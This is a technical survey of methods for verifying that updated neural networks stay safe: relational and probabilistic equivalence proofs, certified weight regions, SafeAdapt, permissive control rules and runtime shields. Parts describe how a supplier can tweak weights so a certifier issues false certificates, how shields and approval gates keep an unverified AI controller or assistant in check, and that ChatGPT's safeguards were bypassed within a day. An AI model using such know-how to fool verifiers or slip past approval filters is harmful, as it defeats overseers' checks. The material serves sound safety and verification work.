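Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, present SABRE, a verification tool that runs two copies of one network on two nearby inputs and tracks the difference between them, much as differential verification does for two networks. When its bound on that difference is too loose, SABRE splits the problem into cases. The usual split is on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative, but SABRE splits on whether the sum is larger in the first run or the second. In a small example from the paper, splitting on the sign of one neuron's sum puts the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on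 the difference puts it between −0.067 and 0.15. SABRE estimates which split will tighten the final bound most and makes that one first.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from seven minutes to two hours. An existing tool that does no splitting settled 115 of them. SABRE settled another 204, whereas two versions that split on single neurons settled 93 and 98. About 60% of the problems remained open, even though the networks are tiny by current standards.

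The same kind of split should work for the difference between an old and a new network, but all the experiments involve two inputs to a single network. Splitting may also help less when the update is small, judging by one result. On the image set CIFAR-10, SABRE did worse overall than the other two versions. The gap was widest when the two inputs had to be very close, where SABRE settled 5 problems and each of the others settled 16. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of unstable neurons in that network and to differences too small for a split to achieve much.

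### From every input to most inputs

A proof for every input fails if a single input breaks the limit, however rare that input is. Li and colleagues argue that this is too strict for compressed networks. If one compressed network exceeds the limit on 0.5% of inputs and another on 10%, a check on all inputs refuses both and gives no sign of which is better. Their method, SimCert, certifies instead that the difference stays within ε on at least a share γ of the region. It works in three steps:

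1. Track the difference through both networks. This gives two linear functions of the inputs, one that is never above the true difference and one that is never below it.
2. Treat each input as random, independent of the others and spread over a fixed range, and compute the mean and variance of both functions.
3. Use Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a small variance can stray far from its mean, to bound the share of inputs on which the difference exceeds ε.

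PROVEN, an earlier method for single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance. Compression usually changes outputs by similar small amounts, so the variance of these changes is low, and using it should tighten the bound. In Li and colleagues' example with one input variable, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs stay within the limit, and Bernstein's, which uses the variance, guarantees 23.6%. Both bounds are very loose here, since a direct calculation from the same two linear functions gives 77.8%. That calculation is easy with one input variable but much harder with hundreds.

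SimCert also handles networks with neurons removed by pruning. The difference at a neuron is defined only if both networks have that neuron, so SimCert replaces each removed neuron with a dummy that always outputs zero. The difference there is the old neuron's output. VeryDiff can pad a smaller layer with zeros in a similar way.

Li and colleagues pruned a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons by 1% to 15% and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. They measured how far the pixel values could move from their originals before the certificate failed. Exempting 0.01% of inputs increased this distance by 9% to 20% compared with a proof for all inputs. With 5% pruning, it rose from 0.310 to 0.372, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

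In return, the engineer gives up the guarantee of containment. If ε fits within the audit's margin, a proof for all inputs shows that the new network never breaks the audit's limits. A proof for 99.99% of inputs shows only that any violations lie in the remaining 0.01%, and does not limit how serious they could be.

The share also depends on how the proof weights the inputs. SimCert measures it by volume, as if every combination of values in the region were equally likely. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, while almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise. Real photographs take up so little of the volume that all of them could fall within the exempted 0.01%. An attacker can also search for exempted inputs.

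Even if real inputs did follow the assumed distribution, rare exceptions would add up. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a certificate that allows one exception in 10,000 decisions allows an average of 3.6 an hour. The exceptions may also occur in a row, because a vehicle's successive camera images are nearly identical. A certificate that covers only most inputs is therefore much better suited to a product recommender, where a rare odd output does little harm, than to a braking system.

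### Hardness and depth

Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so a network with n of them can behave like up to 2ⁿ different linear functions, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Anyone can confirm a violation by running both networks on the input, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for ε equivalence and, as Teuber and colleagues proved, for Top-1 equivalence. The version with a confidence threshold is at least as hard. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can quickly solve every instance of an NP-complete problem. The tools still do well on many real pairs because the two networks are similar.

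Proofs also get weaker as networks get deeper. Every unstable neuron adds a little imprecision, and later layers multiply it. In Li and colleagues' tests on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the distance that SimCert could certify for 99.99% of inputs fell from 0.032 with three layers to 0.017 with four. Larger input regions also weaken proofs, because they make more neurons unstable. In one of Fukuda and colleagues' experiments, the average number of unstable neurons rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068 when all the inputs could vary instead of an eighth of them.

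Teuber and colleagues warn that tracking may help less when the two networks' weights differ more. The method therefore suits light pruning or rounding of weights better than long retraining, which can change every weight.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs ignore the rounding that occurs when a network runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how this affects a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier guarantees that a network will give the same class to every image within a certain distance of a given one. It avoids rounding errors in its own calculations but assumes that the network makes none.

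Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested. In each case, the certifier guaranteed that two images would get the same class, but the running network gave them different classes. At first, Murray found these only at distances of about two millionths or less, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 at which people normally use these certificates. At the normal distances, a search starting from ordinary test images found no false certificates.

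The result changed when an adversary could choose the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel out. But the network's 32-bit numbers are spaced 0.0625 apart near a million, so each neuron's value loses its finer detail. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal distance, but 24 of those certificates were false. The same method produced at least 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing images and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 7.9% of those issued.

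Murray's experiments concern the robustness of single networks, but the danger also applies to comparing two networks. In exact arithmetic, the altered network is almost identical to the original, so a proof that ignores rounding could certify the two as nearly equivalent. This matters if the auditor does not trust the supplier of the new version.

Murray fixes the problem by calculating a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and adding it to the margin that the certificate requires. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates that the search found. It rejects few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. The same idea works for two networks: if rounding moves the old outputs by at most r and the new ones by at most r′, the running systems differ by at most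 ε + r + r′, which must fit within the audit's margin.

### How large the networks can be

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives the best picture of the sizes involved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

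Most of the problems concern a single network, but a new version of the competition's specification language can describe properties that involve several. Engineers can now specify a comparison between an old and a new network in a format that many tools read.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems let only one pixel vary. Vision transformers, the networks closest in architecture to language models, appear in several sets of problems, including one on image generators with up to 68 million parameters. The set designed to test verifiers on transformers used networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as the image classifier and over a million times as many as the transformers in that set. Murray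 mentions recent work that certifies the robustness of networks with billions of parameters, using a single number that limits how fast a network's output can change. But that number does not bound the difference between two networks.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool with a late bug accounts for 955 of the 1,135 such answers, but the winning tool also gave one. A "yes" from a verifier is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

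For now, engineers who work with language models can apply these methods to small components around the model. One set of problems in the competition concerns filters with about 4,000 parameters. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, here reduced to 30, and the filter uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The tools try to prove that the filter gives the same answer throughout a box that contains many rewordings of a sentence. An engineer who retrains such a filter could compare the old and new versions on every point in the box. If the language model also changes, the numbers for the same sentence may fall outside the box, in which case the proof no longer covers that sentence.

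## Certifying a range of weight changes in advance

A verifier that compares an old and a new network usually starts from scratch after every update, however small. An engineer who updates often can save work by reusing parts of an earlier proof, or by proving before any update that every setting of the weights within a certain range is acceptable. Updates that stay within that range then need no new proof.

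### Reusing the old proof

When a verifier splits a problem into cases, for instance by the sign of a neuron's sum, the splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases it finally proves. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree from the old network's proof and starts the new network's proof at the leaves. It also removes splits that helped little the first time. In the paper's small worked example, a proof from scratch analyses nine cases. Reusing the tree reduces this to five, and also removing one unhelpful split reduces it to three.

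This reuse cannot produce a wrong certificate, because the leaves together cover every input in the region and IVAN checks each leaf again on the new network. A tree that fits the new network badly only makes verification slower. But the tree refers to particular neurons, so both networks must have the same architecture.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a proof from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Larger changes reduce the benefit. For one MNIST network, IVAN was 4.4 times as fast with 16-bit weights but only 2.0 times as fast with 8-bit weights. When they randomly perturbed every weight by 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh proof on four of the five networks.

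Later tools, such as I-IVAN, also reuse case splits from related networks, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). The method in that paper instead reuses what a verifier has already ruled out for one network in later queries about the same network. That could shorten an audit with many queries, but it doesn't help after the network is updated.

### When a stored proof still applies

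*Learning to Formulate* (2026), which is about designing hardware and software together, gives a general rule for keeping parts of a proof after a change. The engineer records what each step depends on. A program then rechecks every changed step and every step that depends on one, and keeps the rest. This is sound if the records are complete and no step depends on itself through a chain of others. The rule works well for ordinary code, where an edit may affect a single function. Fine-tuning often changes every weight, so almost no step of a proof about the network could be kept.

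A proof about a network can still survive such a change if it has some slack. Suppose an update changes only the last layer. The old proof showed that the correct class leads a rival by at least m everywhere in the region, and that the list of numbers entering the last layer never has a length above η. Write ‖E‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The update can then reduce the lead by at most √2·‖E‖·η, so the correct class stays ahead of the rival if

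‖E‖ < m / (√2·η).

Ugare and colleagues prove a more general condition under which the old tree is still sufficient. For m = 0.6 and η = 10, the limit is about 0.042. If the layer has 2,560 weights and all change by the same amount, the limit for each weight is less than 0.001.

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store more of the proof. Continual learning means training a network on one task after another, which often makes it forget the earlier ones. For each proved property, they save a range for every neuron. A program can then check, one layer at a time, that inputs within a layer's saved ranges always produce outputs within the next layer's ranges. The program repeats this check after retraining. If the check fails, the program tries to prove the property again, and if that fails too, it corrects the network.

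Suppose the saved range of a neuron is −1 to 3, and after retraining its weighted sum, before the bias, lies between 1 and 4. The bias must be at least −2 to keep the lower end inside the range and at most −1 to keep the upper end inside. The program picks the midpoint, −1.5. If the weighted sum could vary by more than 4, no bias would work, and the program would search for wider ranges that still imply the property.

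Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and certified that tiny changes to 25 test images would not alter its answers. They then retrained it on 5 to 9. Ordinary retraining lost all 25 certificates, while their method kept them all. Most of this result comes from a much simpler step, adding ten examples per certificate to the new training data, which also kept all 25 on its own. Only one of 45 networks needed its biases corrected.

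The certificates protected very little beyond those 25 images. In another experiment the network learned the digits in five pairs, starting with 0 and 1. All 25 certificates still held after the four rounds of retraining, but overall accuracy fell to 34.2%, and accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 fell to zero. Adding 20% of the original training data raised the final accuracy to 89.5%.

### A box of acceptable weights

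Pham and Sun's method learns only after training whether a certificate has survived. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the proof first. Let θ be the audited network's weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) be the penalty that a network with these weights gets on input x when the correct answer is y. The penalty could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weights that contains θ and satisfies

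E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the inputs of the old task. With δ = 0.1, every network in T is at least 90% accurate on that task. This makes T a certified weight region, a set of weights that provably meets a stated requirement at every point. The set that contains only θ qualifies if the audited network does, but it allows no updates, so the aim is to find a large one.

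Searching through regions of every possible shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, which give each weight its own range. They use interval propagation over these ranges to bound how badly any network in the box can perform. For each example, they compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class still wins, every network in the box gets that example right. The share of such examples is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box. This bound is cautious because it counts an example as wrong if any network in the box might get it wrong, even if no single network gets all of those examples wrong.

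Suppose a filter blocks a message when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. Three messages that it should block have the features (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1.5), so their scores are 5, 3 and 0.5. If each weight may change by up to r, the scores can fall by at most 4r, 3r and 2.5r. With r = 0.1, all three scores stay positive. With r = 0.3, the last could fall to −0.25, so the filter is guaranteed to block only the first two messages.

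The search for a good box alternates between enlarging the box and increasing the coefficient of a penalty term whenever the guaranteed accuracy is too low. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead and recomputes the certificate with real accuracy at the end. As the search goes on, it gives wide ranges to weights that hardly matter and very narrow ranges to the important ones, so the largest box is often not the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes along the way and stop early.

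Once there is a certified range for each weight (the box), the engineer can train the network in any way, provided they move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest endpoint. This is called projection. If the range is 0.42 to 0.61 and a training step would move the weight to 0.70, projection sets it to 0.61. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or algorithm, so even malicious data cannot break it. To check an update, an auditor only has to compare each weight with its range.

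Errors also don't add up over a long series of updates the way they do in a chain of approximate simulations, because every version has to lie in the same box. If each new task also needs protection, the weights must lie in the boxes of all the tasks so far, which leaves less room for change each time.

The guarantee concerns an average, so it is much weaker than trace containment. Two networks in the box may both be 90% accurate and fail on completely different inputs.

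### The Hoeffding margin

The definition refers to the average over all inputs of the task, but an engineer has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality covers the difference. If the penalty always lies between a and b, and the engineer draws N independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − β the true average is at most

sample average + (b − a)·√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

When each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, b − a = 1. At 99% confidence, the margin is √(4.605 / 20,000), or about 0.015, with 10,000 examples, and 0.048 with 1,000. To certify 90% accuracy with 10,000 examples, the accuracy guaranteed across the box must therefore be about 91.5% on the sample. Even if no example fails, this method cannot certify an error rate below about 1.5% with 10,000 examples.

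One sample is enough for the infinitely many networks in the box because the engineer applies the inequality to the worst-case penalty on each example, which depends only on the box and not on the network that training later produces. If the average of this worst-case penalty is below δ, the average penalty of every network in the box is also below δ.

For this to work, the engineer must fix the box before drawing the sample. The search enlarges the box until the examples it uses only just meet the limit, so the box fits those examples better than it fits new ones. In an extreme case, a search that uses a single example could produce a box full of networks that score perfectly when checked on that example but get almost everything else wrong.

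The same bias arises if an engineer saves 20 boxes and uses the final sample to pick the best. Dividing the 1% error probability by 20 corrects for this and raises the margin only from 0.015 to 0.0195. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require independent held-out examples, but their pseudocode for continual learning uses the same data for training and for the box search. Anyone who follows it should add a final check on fresh data.

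### Tests on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network on five pairs of MNIST digits, one pair at a time. All its layers could change within the box. In the hardest setting, where the network had to tell apart all the digits seen so far, it was about as accurate as networks trained with uncertified methods for reducing forgetting, though every method got worse as the number of digits grew. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

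The box left little room for learning unless the engineer knew in advance what the model would have to learn. In the hardest setting, a box computed without special precautions allowed an accuracy of only 20% on the second pair. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair raised this to 39%. Using some examples of the second pair to decide which weights to freeze raised it to 73%. Results varied a lot between runs, but the difference is large. A developer who plans to add a language or a type of patient later would benefit from collecting some data for it before computing the box.

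For CIFAR-10, the researchers used ResNet18, a much deeper image classifier. They trained the whole network on the first pair of classes, then updated only its final part, which the main text describes as a single linear layer. Accuracy was again similar to that of uncertified methods. The guaranteed accuracy was lower than those methods achieved in practice, as expected of a worst-case bound.

The experiments on text changed even less of the system. Five existing models turned each text into a list of numbers, and a linear layer used the list to classify the text as hate speech or not. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained this layer on one collection of comments, computed a box for it, and updated it on five other collections. They did the same with a classifier of positive and negative reviews, trained on English and updated on other languages. The boxes guaranteed useful accuracy on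 the original task, though accuracy on the new one was sometimes slightly lower. The models that produced the numbers stayed frozen, so these results apply to retraining a filter attached to a language model, not to fine-tuning the model itself.

Depth is the main obstacle to going further. Suppose ten neurons form a chain, and each multiplies its input by a weight of 1. If every weight can vary by 10%, an input of 1 can produce anything from 0.35 to 2.59, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for a single neuron. Since a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, the search gives early layers very narrow ranges, and in a deep network it may allow their weights almost no change.

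Some researchers have tried to protect language models less formally, by finding the weights on which safe behaviour depends and restricting them during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines four ways of finding such weights. The sets found with different datasets overlapped poorly, so an engineer can't be confident of restricting the right ones. Even a consistent set would not certify the model's behaviour, because nobody would have proved anything about the weights that can still change.

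### SafeAdapt: no exceptions in a finite world

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the box method to agents that learn from rewards. Its environments have finitely many states, so the proof can cover every relevant state without a sample or a Hoeffding margin.

The engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. A state is critical if at least one action in it is unsafe. Every network in the box must give its highest probability to a safe action in every critical state. The agent always takes its most probable action, so if it starts in a safe state, the next state is also safe, and by induction it never reaches an unsafe one. This is a safety property that holds for every trace, unlike a limit on average error.

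The search needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions. Suppose a state has M safe actions with a total probability S above M/(1+M).

1. The average probability of a safe action is S/M, which is more than 1/(1+M). At least one safe action therefore has a probability above 1/(1+M).
2. The unsafe actions share the remaining 1 − S, which is less than 1/(1+M). Each of them therefore has a probability below 1/(1+M).
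3. The most probable action is therefore safe.

With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3. Below it, the agent can switch to the unsafe action even as the total probability of the safe actions rises. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the agent acts safely. With 0.38 and 0.23 against 0.39, the total rises to 0.61, but the agent takes the unsafe action. SafeAdapt therefore requires the total to exceed the threshold in every critical state, for every network in the box. It calculates the threshold, M/(1+M), from the largest M of any state, since the threshold grows with M.

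The agent then learns the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a projection after every update. It doesn't need a run-time filter to block its actions.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 sheet of ice without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges the apples. They compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and with a method that penalises changes to weights important for the old task. The table shows how safe the updated agents were on the old task, averaged over ten training runs.

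| Environment | Training on the new task | Share of critical states safe | Share of runs safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Frozen Lake | With a penalty | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | With a penalty | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three methods learned the new Frozen Lake layout perfectly. On the old layout, after unconstrained training, the agent chose wrongly in only 12% of the critical states, but nine in ten runs were unsafe because its usual route passed through one of those states.

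The Poisoned Apple results are more worrying for an auditor who relies on tests. The two uncertified methods produced agents that would step onto a poisoned apple in some states, but no observed run reached those states. An auditor who watched only the runs would have passed these agents. A different starting square, or a disturbance that pushed an agent off its usual path, could have led to a violation. SafeAdapt's certificate covers every critical state, whether or not the agent visits it in a test.

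### What SafeAdapt assumes

The proof requires a list of all critical states and a safe action in each. A program can generate this list for a small grid, but not for a vehicle that navigates by camera. The list also has to be complete, because the certificate allows any unsafe action that the engineer's rule fails to mark.

The rule describes the old task, so the certificate doesn't show that the agent avoids the holes in the new layout. In Frozen Lake, each input includes a label that identifies the task, and the certificate covers only inputs with the old task's label. A company that wants to certify both tasks needs a rule for each.

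The agent must also take its most probable action every time. In a state with three safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 0.75, so the unsafe action can have a probability of almost 25%. An agent that samples its actions, as language models usually do, could soon take the unsafe one.

Finally, the box may not contain any network that does the new task well. When Anisimov and colleagues enlarged the Frozen Lake grid to 8 × 8, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old layout but succeeded on the new one in only 88% of runs, whereas the uncertified methods always succeeded. The box also doesn't guarantee that the agent still does its old job. On the 4 × 4 grid, SafeAdapt's agents reached the old goal in 90% of runs, and in the rest they neither reached it nor fell into a hole. If no network in the box is good enough, the engineer has to look for a different box or make an update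 outside the box, which needs its own proof.

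## Keeping a new controller within a verified set of allowed actions

A certified weight region covers only networks with the old architecture, and good updates may lie outside it. For cars, aircraft and robots, engineers can instead write a permissive rule, which allows several actions in each state, and prove once that every sequence of allowed actions is safe. The proof covers any controller that always picks an allowed action, whether it is a formula, a look-up table or a neural network. The rule is the envelope, so a new controller has to follow it but doesn't otherwise have to resemble the old one.

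SafeAdapt's list of safe actions is a rule of this kind for a small grid. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a rule about them has to be a formula rather than a list.

### A braking rule

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its controller chooses an acceleration a every T seconds and can't change it in between, so T acts as a reaction time. The car's speed is v, its distance from the obstacle is d, and its strongest braking is B. At full braking, the car needs v²/(2B) to stop. The rule always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration if the car could still stop in time after T seconds of it:

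d − (vT + aT²/2) > (v + aT)²/(2B).

Here, a is negative when the car brakes, and the formula applies when the car is still moving after T seconds. For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and is 52 metres from an obstacle, with full braking of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

| Action for the next 0.5 s | Distance covered | New speed | Distance then needed to stop | Total | Allowed at 52 m? |
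|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.4 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | 40.0 m | yes |
| Hold speed | 10.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 50.0 m | yes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.3 m | 21.0 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.4 m | no |

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts in a state from which it can stop in time, and every allowed action leads to another such state. The rule allows full braking in all of these states, so there is always at least one allowed action. The car therefore never hits the obstacle.

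One controller holds its speed when it is 52 metres from the obstacle. Half a second later it is 42 metres away, and the rule requires it to brake at about 4 m/s² or harder. It is safe if it does so and keeps following the rule. A second controller accelerates at 52 metres, which the rule forbids. Half a second later it is 41.75 metres away and needs 44.1 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at almost 5 metres per second.

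A controller can optimise comfort or energy use as long as it follows the rule. Checking a controller against the rule can raise false alarms, because the controller may never reach the states in which it would break the rule.

### Proving that a network obeys the rule

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present VerSAILLE, a method for checking a neural controller before deployment:

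1. Engineers describe the vehicle's motion and the permissive rule in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine decisions with differential equations. They prove the rule safe or take an existing proof from the literature.
2. A method called ModelPlex turns the rule into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. For the braking rule, this is essentially the inequality above, plus the option of full braking.
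3. A network verifier searches for a state from which the car could still stop in time, but in which the network picks an action that breaks the formula.
4. If no such state exists, the car with this network is safe for a trip of any length.

After an update, engineers only have to repeat the last two steps, because the proof about the physics doesn't mention the network.

The formulas contain squares of speeds, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an algorithm called Mosaic. It encloses each curve between straight lines, passes the linear problems to an existing verifier, and checks every apparent violation against the exact formula. For ReLU networks, this method is sound and complete with respect to the formula.

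A trained cruise-control network with four layers of 64 neurons chose an unsafe action on about 3% of inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. Because the tool lists every region that contains violations, some of the further training runs could start inside those regions. After two rounds, the network satisfied the rule except when the car was almost touching the one in front, where an emergency brake could take over. Checking the retrained network took 124 seconds.

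Other tools follow the network and the car's motion together, step by step, so they can cover only a limited time. The best of four such tools took 711 seconds to prove the original network safe for 0.1 seconds of driving, starting from 0.009% of the states. However, the example car is unrealistic. Its maximum braking is 100 units, which would be about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

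The aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues examined are more realistic. Each network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the previous advice determines which network is used. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two of the eight networks passed and six failed. In one failure, the network tells a pilot who is already climbing to descend, and there is a near-collision six seconds later. Even the two that passed had violations when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. The proofs also leave out the advice "clear of conflict", so they don't show that a network warns the pilot whenever it should.

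Formal verification can find risks that simulation misses. One airship controller flew for 30,000 time steps in simulated random wind without crashing, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Only particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind almost never produced, would expose them.

The largest networks in these experiments have 270 neurons. That is enough for a controller that receives a few measurements, but far too few for one that steers using camera images.

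### Replacing a conventional controller on a Segway

When nobody has written a permissive rule, the old controller can serve as the reference. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) uses this approach for the software of a two-wheeled Segway robot. Three conventional controllers keep the robot balanced, and Attala substitutes a neural network for the one that corrects tilt. The old controller multiplies the tilt error by one constant and the error's rate of change by another, then adds the results. The network's output must match that sum to within a tolerance ε.

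The proof uses the proof assistant Isabelle for the software around the network and the network verifier Marabou for the network itself. To make the problem manageable for Marabou, Attala divides the range of each of the two inputs into intervals and checks every combination, so 20 intervals per input would mean 400 checks. If a check fails, Marabou returns an input that causes the failure, which the engineer can use in retraining.

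Once the network passes, properties of the original software still hold to within the tolerance ε. For example, Attala proved that, with certain settings, the original software sets both motors to a fixed multiple of the tilt angle. With the network in place, the motor values may differ from that multiple by up to ε.

The method applies only to controllers that read all their inputs, then produce their outputs, and store nothing between cycles. Many conventional controllers need memory because they add up past errors, but the Segway's tilt controller doesn't. Tolerances accumulate over successive updates, as they do for approximate simulation, so an engineer should compare each new network with the original formula.

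This envelope is much narrower than the braking rule. A network that reacted quite differently from the old controller would fall outside it, even if it balanced the robot better. Staying close to the old commands also does not prove that the robot stays upright, because the model describes the software and not the physics of balancing. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Foster, 2025) continues this work for software in which one or more controllers are networks.

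### Filtering actions while the system runs

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can check each action just before the system carries it out. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A switch monitors the state and hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. In the braking example, the simple controller applies full braking, and the switch evaluates the inequality. When the second controller commands acceleration at 52 metres, the car brakes instead.

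*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute such a filter, called a shield, automatically. The method starts from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do. An algorithm treats these as a game between the system and the environment, and finds every state from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

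Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. The shield has to intervene while the tank still looks safe, since waiting until 99 litres would be too late.

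A shield can be placed before the policy, where it limits the policy to a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement works with a finished policy that was built without the shield. In both cases, the shield interferes as little as the model of the environment allows, blocking an action only if some environment behaviour consistent with the model could then make a violation unavoidable.

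The same idea works for the office assistant. A small program in front of the *publish* function could block every call until a person has approved the text. The company could then replace the language model as often as it liked, and the assistant would still never publish without approval, provided it had no other way to publish.

### What the filter certifies

The guarantee covers the policy and the filter together, not the policy alone, which may make many unsafe choices. Training behind a shield can even encourage them. In one variant that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the learner proposes an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a safe one, and the resulting reward is credited to the unsafe action. Unsafe actions can then become part of the learned policy, so the shield has to stay on after training. The certificate doesn't apply if the company copies this policy to a machine without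 a shield. A VerSAILLE proof, in contrast, covers the network itself and needs no filter as long as its assumptions hold.

A filtered system can also be safe but useless. If a new driving policy always proposes to accelerate, the filter keeps overruling it, and passengers get a very uncomfortable ride. Interventions per hour are worth recording after each update, since a sudden rise shows that the new policy relies more on the filter than the old one did.

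A filter that monitors only one run can enforce safety properties, but it can't enforce secrecy or other hyperproperties, or a limit on what many copies do together.

### When no safe action is left

A filter needs a safe action to fall back on. For the office assistant, refusing to publish is always possible. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, so it has no safe fallback if an obstacle is 35 metres away. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one safe action, but only if the system starts in a state from which it can win the game and the environment behaves as the model allows. The guarantee no longer holds if a tank's valve sticks or its inflow reaches 3 litres per second.

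ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed, can also monitor this assumption. It can derive a check that compares the measured motion with the motion that the proof allows. Suppose the car brakes fully 52 metres from the obstacle, but the road is icy and the car slows at only 2 m/s². The model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s after half a second, and the sensors measure 19 m/s. The monitor detects the mismatch at once, but too late to prevent a collision, because the car is now 42 metres from the obstacle and needs 90 metres to stop.

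Engineers can allow for this by proving the rule for weaker brakes. With B = 2 m/s², a car at 20 metres per second may hold its speed for another half-second only if it is more than 110 metres away, compared with 50 for B = 5. The certificate then covers icy roads too, but the car must keep the longer distance on dry roads unless it can reliably detect which kind of road it is on.

### The dispute over general AI

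Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue for extending this approach to advanced AI. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
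- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also expect that once the specification and verification methods exist, checking a new system will take much less work, as it does for a retrained cruise-control network.

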